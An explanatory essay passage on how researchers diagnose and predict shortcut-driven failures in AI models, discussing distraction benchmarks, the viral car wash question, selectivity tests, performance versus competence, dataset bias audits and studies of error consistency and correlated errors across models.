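Lee, Jo and colleagues made this comparison in *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), using a benchmark called NoisyBench. They took eleven existing tests, covering tasks such as answering questions from documents, solving mathematical problems and using software tools. They gave seven models the original questions, then the same questions with a random document, a random chat history or a misleading text written to resemble the question. The table gives the average scores of four of the models.

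| Model | Original | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues report that the scores of state-of-the-art models drop by up to 80%. The 80% drop is for the last model in the table, which is small and was already weak. It also depends on the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and one of the model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven tests, the model's overall loss would be about 45%.

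A random document contains no hint about the answer, so distraction most likely caused the losses in that column. Misleading documents may also exploit a shortcut, such as trusting a passage because it resembles the question. On a test that requires combining information from several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell only from 84.0 to 81.0 with a random document, but to 33.0 with a misleading one. On competition mathematics, where it didn't need documents, random and misleading documents had similar effects (81.3 and 83.2, down from 87.7). However, DeepSeek-R1 lost much more to misleading text than to random text in mathematics too. Trusting a relevant-looking document isn't always a mistake, since a system that answers questions from documents is supposed to use them.

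The paper confuses misleading text with random documents in one place. It says that "mere random distractors" are enough to make models behave badly, and cites results on BBQ, a test of social bias, where Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. In the paper's results table, these are the scores with misleading text. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

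### Distraction without a shortcut

Irrelevant text lowers some newer models' scores only slightly. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 Olympiad-level math problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 82.8% to 80.3%, Kimi K2 Thinking's from 74.8% to 70.8% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.5% to 67.8%. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% with or without the passages, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

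These models were apparently not using anything in the plays to find an answer. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning that one model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for a simpler set of problems, and found that it briefly described the text as irrelevant and then continued with the problem. But its reasoning was shorter than usual, by 12.4% before the first possible answer and by 36.1% after it, where the model would normally check its work.

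The researchers then took pieces of reasoning that were almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model rewrite that stretch. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model finished its reasoning within the stretch 21% of the time. When 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem, it did so 46% of the time and used words like "wait" and "but" less often. Since the earlier reasoning was the same in both cases, the extra text must have made the model stop sooner. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could easily have mistaken this early stopping for a shortcut.

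Studies of what happens inside smaller models also suggest that unrelated text disturbs a model in a general way. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined how the sentence "Computers are useful" affects a model completing "The capital of Germany is". The sentence lowers the model's score for "Berlin" without suggesting another city, whereas a sentence about the capital of France raises the score. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a similar benefit from related text. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about people speaking Russian in Russia steered the model towards Spanish.

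Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm to a few attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. When a question included irrelevant text, these heads passed on content related to it and gave less support to the right answer. The researchers used simple factual questions to identify about ten such heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. Blocking those heads from reading the added text recovered on average 57% of the lost accuracy on four other tasks, so the shortcut is probably not specific to one task. But the internal analysis covered only five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, so it's uncertain whether this explanation holds for the much larger models that took the economics exam.

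## What a failure shows about its cause

In February 2026 a trick question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The models may have learned to recommend walking for short distances. But a model could also give this answer because it treated the car as already at the car wash, because it favors whatever saves fuel, or because it stopped reasoning too early, as Qwen3-32B did after the passages from Shakespeare. The diagnosis premise holds that a system's errors reveal which features it relies on, but one wrong answer is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

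Asking repeatedly at least rules out flukes. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question once and then ten more times. Eleven models said "drive" the first time, but only five of them said it in all ten later runs. The models that chose walking nearly always explained that the distance was short and walking saves fuel.

The explanations that models give for their answers are weak evidence about the cause of a failure. In the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving to the car wash because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but concluded each time that one should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might have to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking.

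### Narrowing down the cause

The crudest way to look for a shortcut is to hold out a whole dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could get many answers right by recognising the source. The drop shows that the ordinary test overestimated the classifier's performance, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible, and some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar kinds of attack. This method also misses any shortcut that works in all the datasets.

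If testers suspect a feature, they can compare cases in which that feature is the same, as the Warwick researchers did with tumours of the same grade. This is useful when nobody can change the feature. If a model does no better than chance within each group, its predictions add no information beyond that feature. If it still does well, it may be using another shortcut. For example, an X-ray model tested within a single hospital could do well by recognising portable machines.

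Testers can also hide part of the input, as researchers did when they cut the speech out of clinical recordings. To find out what a finished model uses, testers can hide a phrase and measure how much the model's preference changes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried this with the car wash question. (This is a different Li from the one who studied the coloured digits.) They replaced either the goal (such as "get my car washed") or the distance with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a phrase with the opposite implication. The table shows how many times more the preference changed when they replaced the distance than the goal.

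| Model | Blank | Vaguer phrase | Opposite phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the distance seems to matter about four times as much as the goal with two of the replacements, but only half as much with the vaguer phrase. One reason is that some replacements change the meaning more than others. The vaguer phrase, "not far from my home", still implies that the car wash is close, while the opposite phrase puts it 100 km away. Li and colleagues therefore treat these results as only a rough indication.

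The best evidence usually comes from a paired test, in which two inputs differ only in the fact that should decide the answer. If the model's answers differ reliably, the change in that fact must be the reason. If they don't, the model may still have taken the fact into account, but not enough to change its answer. In the worked example with the 95% shortcut, the core feature affected only the predictor's confidence, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the predictor ignored the feature.

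### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues could measure such weaker effects in seven open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves and whose exact probabilities they can read. The score for a question was

s = ln P("walk") − ln P("drive")

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as likely as "drive". The researchers computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash should always be negative and hardly depend on distance. If the model treats the car as just one more consideration, the two curves should have a similar shape, with the car wash curve lower.

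The curves had a similar shape in all seven models. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, and both scores fell as the distance grew. It still preferred to walk to the car wash at 1 km. Among the distances tested, it first preferred to drive at 2 km for the car wash and 5 km for coffee.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six. But its preference for walking was already weak, at only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to reverse it. On average, its score was 2.5 lower for the car wash than for coffee. Qwen3-4B's score was 10.1 lower, but it still recommended walking because it had started from +26.7. So a model's recommendation doesn't reliably show how strongly it reacted to the mention of a car wash, and a model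 can recommend driving without treating the car's presence as a requirement.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Even a model that takes into account that the car has to be there might become more confident about driving as the distance grows, because distance is a second reason to drive. So a sloping curve is not conclusive, especially for GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving at every distance. Also, the coffee question doesn't mention washing a car, so the word "car" might explain part of the shift.

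The form of the test also affects how models answer. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two answers without letting the models write anything first. Wunderlich asked for a reason as well as an answer and put the car wash 50 metres away. In that test, GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving in only one of ten runs.

### Selectivity

Outsiders can see only the written answers of many models. To test such models, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios with two versions each. An unstated requirement applies in the "active" version, and a small edit removes it in the "removed" version. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object that is too heavy to carry with one that isn't. For the car wash, one could ask about going there to buy a gift card, in which case walking is fine.

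Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the option that respects the requirement when it applies, and pR the probability that it chooses the same option when the requirement is absent. The model's selectivity is

S = pA − pR

A model that always makes the right choice has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has S = 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on a test containing only active versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was about 0.82. It ranked first of the ten models on the active versions but fourth by selectivity. The table shows six of the models.

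| | pA | pR | S | 95% interval for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.82–0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.74–0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.31–0.51 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

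Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective, but for the top four models the difference from the raters is within the margin of error. The human figure is also inflated because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version.

In CORE-100, all ten models respected a requirement that wasn't there more often than they overlooked an unstated one that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the first mistake in 19 of the 100 scenarios, and there was no scenario in which it usually made the second. The pairs therefore lead to a different diagnosis from the viral question, which makes it look as if models overlook unstated requirements.

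Models overlooked requirements mostly in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The average pA was 0.73 in these scenarios and at least 0.92 in every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. This comparison is exploratory and includes only 16 scenarios of the car wash type, but it suggests that the blind spot is much narrower than unstated requirements in general.

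Grading can also produce a false diagnosis. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the instructions named the requirement from the active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes. Anyone relying on the first set of grades would have concluded that the models could hardly ever set a requirement aside.

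High selectivity shows that a model's answer depends on the edited fact, but it doesn't show how the model uses that fact. A model might have learned that questions about couches usually call for a van. To rule this out, testers would need different pairs, such as a full suitcase and an empty one.

### Performance and competence

Suppose the tests do show that a model recommended walking because the distance was short. Some people would also conclude that it doesn't understand what a car wash is for. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind such conclusions in *Deflating Deflationism*. A system that has an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is sufficient. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the ability, since something else may explain its successes. They compare this to a student who does well on one teacher's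 arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, and who may have memorised the first teacher's questions.

A failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. For example, language models used to have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. The failure is therefore better explained by how the model receives the word than by an inability to count.

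Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge in particular circumstances. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They probably do know something about gravity, and drop toys because they are clumsy.

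Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the ability to learn language than his failure to speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. The second can change how a failure looks. Image networks confidently label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which people would never do unprompted, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same kind of labels, they agreed with the networks more often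 than they would by chance.

Other failures remain after such adjustments. Nine convolutional networks were at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The people and the networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out sharper eyesight as an explanation. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability to make this judgment.

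Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can make language models fail. The first is the form of the question. Models often do better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when the models are asked which is better English. The second is a lack of computation, since a model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out its reasoning. The third is interference, as a small network can learn a general method of addition and still make mistakes because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

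A difference in preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but the people had received training and feedback and the models hadn't. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

The car wash failure also depends on the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers in 20 attempts at the bare question. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. This suggests the model already had the necessary knowledge. But Jo tested only the version in which driving is right, so the prompt might have just made the model more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tried three other prompts on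 four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), also checked whether the answers mentioned the requirement that the car be at the car wash. With Jo's instructions alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it and recommended driving in all 100 attempts. When the same instructions were part of a product's longer prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one version and in 6 of 20 with another, and only two of those six answers mentioned the requirement. The model evidently contained the necessary information but did not reliably use it.

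### Systematic errors

One reply is that the distinction between performance and competence does not fit language models. People find sentences harder with each level of nesting because their working memory is limited. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect more time or memory to change how language models handle such sentences. On this view, the models' errors reflect what they know. But the general claim that extra computation makes no difference is hard to defend. Millière and Rathkopf note that reasoning models do better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they can write more before answering.

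A better reply is that systematic errors are evidence about competence, because we would expect them from a mistaken rule but not from distraction. Failures also count directly against a claim that a system has mastered a general rule. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examined a network that its makers had described as perfectly systematic in interpreting an artificial language. The network interpreted some strings correctly but failed on slightly altered versions of them.

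*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they may pass the exam without understanding them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't rhyme.

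Seven models defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they had a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Rhyme may also be an unfair test for a system that receives words in chunks.

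The same study shows that not all such errors come from a consistent misconception. The researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means random guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. A model that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o did may not have one consistent mistaken rule to discover.

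A systematic error is good evidence about the rule a model follows under the test conditions, but weaker evidence about what it could do under others. The pattern-of-failure argument relies mostly on the first kind of evidence. An attacker who knows that a deployed model decides by distance doesn't need to know whether a better prompt would make it take the car into account. The developer does, because a problem that a better prompt can solve may be much easier to fix than a missing ability.

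### Human shortcuts

People make systematic errors too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. In both cases, familiar wording seems to trigger the usual answer before anyone checks the details.

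In some situations, people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Psychologists usually explain this error as reliance on a rule of thumb, not a general inability to reason about probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a double standard in which researchers excuse such errors in people but count them against models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

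Wunderlich reports that when 10,000 people answered the car wash question by choosing between "drive" and "walk", only 71.5% chose "drive". He compares this with GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs. But the two figures measure different things, since each person answered once and GPT-5 answered repeatedly. Perhaps most people would always say "drive" and the rest would always misread the question, or perhaps everyone is sometimes careless. Finding out would require asking the same people several times. It would also require asking them about the gift card, because some of the 71.5% may simply prefer to drive.

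Human shortcuts show that a system can have a blind spot without lacking the relevant knowledge, though this doesn't make machine shortcuts harmless. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" even though they know that Noah built it. Someone who wants to exploit this blind spot only needs to know which question to ask.

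## Whether blind spots can be predicted

The prediction premise is that someone who knows which feature a system relies on can tell where it will fail before testing it there. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier, because anyone who already knows the wrong answer can usually find a feature that would lead to it. For example, once the car wash question had spread, it was easy to think of explanations for the models' answers, but predicting the failure would have been much harder.

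### What counts as a prediction

Researchers can try to predict whether a system will fail on a new kind of data, which inputs it will fail on, what wrong answer it will give, and whether other systems will fail in the same way. Being able to predict one of these does not guarantee being able to predict another. For example, after the study of wildlife cameras, researchers could expect a classifier to make more mistakes at a new site, but could not predict which animals it would misidentify.

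The HANS test came close to doing all of this at once, because its makers knew beforehand which wrong answer the word-overlap rule would give, and all four models mostly gave it. By contrast, the distance curves for the car wash question explained an already known failure. They would count as a prediction only if someone used them to find new questions that models get wrong.

A useful prediction also has to improve on the obvious guess. Models nearly always do worse on harder questions, so predicting that they will do so again helps neither developers nor attackers.

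### Ranking the risks in a dataset

If a shortcut comes from the data, it should be possible to find likely candidates before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called G-AUDIT. It ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, by utility and detectability, which resemble predictivity and availability. Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the right answer, and detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the input. An attribute is a serious risk only if both are high.

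The formula for utility is

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer Y, in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute A. Suppose half the moles in a collection are malignant, and a ruler lies next to 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. The uncertainty is 1 bit for someone who can't see whether there is a ruler and 0.72 bits for someone who can, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. G-AUDIT rescales the result so that 1 means the attribute settles the answer.

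To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. If the attribute is correlated with the diagnosis, the network may instead recognise the disease and predict the attribute from that. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced a forerunner of G-AUDIT. They labelled some images as carrying a mark that did not exist, and gave this label to malignant cases more often than to benign ones. Networks still predicted the label better than chance. Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT therefore both control for the diagnosis when they audit images.

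Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions, and got these results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

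The year and dimensions of a photograph have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had scaled all the images to the same size, so the network must have recovered the original height from other traces.

Rulers are a better-known possible shortcut, since earlier studies had found networks using them as a sign of melanoma. This audit did not cover rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues included them when they audited another collection of skin images, HAM10000. Rulers ranked third, behind the source of the image and the patient's skin type. If that ranking is right, a developer who had read about rulers and removed only those would have left two greater risks in place.

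The best evidence for such rankings comes from artefacts that Pavlak and colleagues planted, such as image compression. They trained hundreds of models and measured how much the AUC fell when they reversed the link between artefact and diagnosis. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.72 and 0.80, so ranking by detectability put roughly 86–90% of pairs in the right order. The audit missed only very light compression, which hardly affected the models.

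The evidence is weaker for attributes that nobody planted. Drenkow and colleagues could recover the year of a photograph almost perfectly from a trained cancer classifier, but this doesn't prove that the classifier used the year, just as identifying the hospital from X-rays didn't prove that a classifier used the hospital. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial marker with about the same utility as the year to the training images, then reversed its link to the diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case rather than a forecast for the clinic, because the marker was always visible and its link to the diagnosis was completely reversed.

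The audit also needs someone who knows the field. Age had the fourth-highest utility, but older people may really be more likely to have the disease, in which case a model should use age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the results as hypotheses. A developer can use them to choose which attributes to vary in a test, but can't predict from them which patients the model will misdiagnose.

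### Predicting errors from the training task

G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that someone has recorded, and nobody has such a list for all the text that goes into a language model. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead based their predictions on what language models are trained to do, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

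Their reasoning about answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer)

In a cipher, only one answer fits the coded message, so the last factor should make no difference. But a model that deciphers imperfectly will treat several answers as possible. Suppose the right sentence is an odd one, and it seems to fit the coded letters ten times as well as an ordinary sentence does. If the ordinary sentence is a hundred times as common, its product is ten times as large, and the model gets the answer wrong.

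The researchers tested this on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
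| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Question | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

The theory also predicts that wrong answers will tend towards more likely text, but this is usually not enough to work out the specific error in advance. GPT-4 counted 30 letters when there were 29, and 30 is a much more common number in text. It decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". But in the same sentence it turned "Copyright" into "Prophetic", which nobody would have predicted.

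McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some inputs are harder for models than others, not that models can't handle them. They chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, since a model that is always right shows no difference between easy and hard inputs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the reasoning model o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the original tests, it did about equally well on common and rare tasks, though its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

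Some of the difference returned on a harder test, in which all the words in a list began with "i". o1-preview was better at sorting these lists alphabetically than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The theory still correctly predicted which task was harder for the model, though that does little to help find wrong answers.

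### Searching for unexpected associations

Both of these approaches test a suspected cause chosen in advance, either a recorded attribute or the probability of a text. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search a trained model without one. The method works on vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A captioning program describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The method then compares how often each of these appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

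For example, the researchers searched a set of portraits for "person" with a model called AIMv2. Smiling faces were 12.3 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole set, and Asian women were 18.7 points more common. Smiling faces were also overrepresented in the results for "good".

The captioning program makes mistakes of its own, but these need not reverse the result. If it mentions a smile in a share α of the pictures that contain one and a share β of those that don't, then on average

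observed excess = (α − β) · true excess

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true excess of 10 points would appear as 7 points. The measured excess has the right sign as long as α is greater than β. Both statements assume that the program is equally reliable on the top-ranked images and on the rest, which could be false if, say, the top-ranked portraits were better lit.

Parent and colleagues also tested whether the associations predicted results on a second set of portraits. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both sets. If the associations were independent and each had an even chance of matching, a result this good would occur only about once in 2,000 attempts. They are not independent, however, since seven of them came from AIMv2. The sizes of the associations were less stable. For example, one model's preference for the word "shirt" shrank from 6.1 points to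 0.4.

In another test, the researchers used the associations to predict which images a model would rank in the top 5%. With 16 associations per query, the average AUC was 0.93. With only two, it was 0.56 for jewellery, so predictions from so few associations were sometimes little better than chance.

It is less clear how well SPELUNKA finds blind spots. On Waterbirds, it listed "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without being told about the backgrounds. But the researchers report only that these words were frequent in the test images, and frequency alone does not show that a model relies on them. Not every association is an error, either. All the portraits show people, so there is no correct way to rank them for "person". Parent and colleagues leave it to people to decide which associations do harm.

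### Errors that change between attempts

A model that answers the same question differently each time sets a limit on all such predictions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how large a part of models' errors is of this kind. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an attempt at a question scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The bias is the average score over many attempts at that question, and the variance is how much the score varies around this average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error, with both added up over all the questions. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time can then be very different:

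| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 30% of questions | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fails each question at random, 30% of the time | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

Someone who has seen the consistent model's answers knows exactly which questions it will fail next time. For the erratic model, earlier answers reveal nothing except the overall rate. (The main results in the paper use a different formula, which compares probability distributions, but the researchers found similar patterns with squared errors.)

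Hägele and colleagues gave several reasoning models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The models' errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. Hard questions might cause both long reasoning and guesswork, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Errors were less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

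As models in the Qwen3 family grew larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. Errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Overall accuracy improved on both. If the trend for easy questions holds more widely, better models will make fewer simple mistakes, but those that remain will be easier to predict. The car wash question fits this, since it takes little reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong every time.

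Critics objected to both the evidence and its interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may be able to justify fewer of the answer options than a long one. In that case, the link between length and inconsistency would come from the questions rather than the models. This is a good objection to a claim about causes, but it matters less for prediction, because answers that follow long reasoning are harder to predict either way.

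*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argues against measuring incoherence as a share of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, and a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In reply, the hot mess paper's researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also agreed that some of their wording had gone too far, but defended the link between incoherence and length as extremely robust. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

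Error-incoherence doesn't depend on whether the questions a model fails have anything in common, which is another reason not to read it as a measure of how unpredictable blind spots are. Suppose a model fails each chemistry question 60% of the time and never fails any others, on an exam that is half chemistry. Its error is again 0.30, with 0.18 from bias² and 0.12 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.4. Nobody can confidently predict whether it will get a particular chemistry question right, but its blind spot is clearly chemistry. Conversely, the questions that the consistent model always fails may have nothing in common, in which case its error-incoherence would be 0 even though nobody could describe its blind spot.

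The measure also depends on how people use the model. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, which reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging ten attempts by the erratic model would cut its variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and its error-incoherence from 0.7 to about 0.19. Averaging therefore reduces the errors that are hardest to predict, but most of the remaining error is systematic, and an attacker could plan for it.

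### Whether models fail alike

Someone who knows one model's mistakes might be able to predict another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other set, with 349 models and usually ten options, two models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

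Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This could matter in hiring. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

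But random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose every model that gets a question wrong chooses among the three wrong options with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Two such models will pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), even if they choose independently. The agreement would come from the question, and two people might agree just as often.

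Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data with this in mind. (Garg was also an author of the earlier study.) They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(a·θ + d)

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as an item, so a tempting wrong option counted as hard to reject. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

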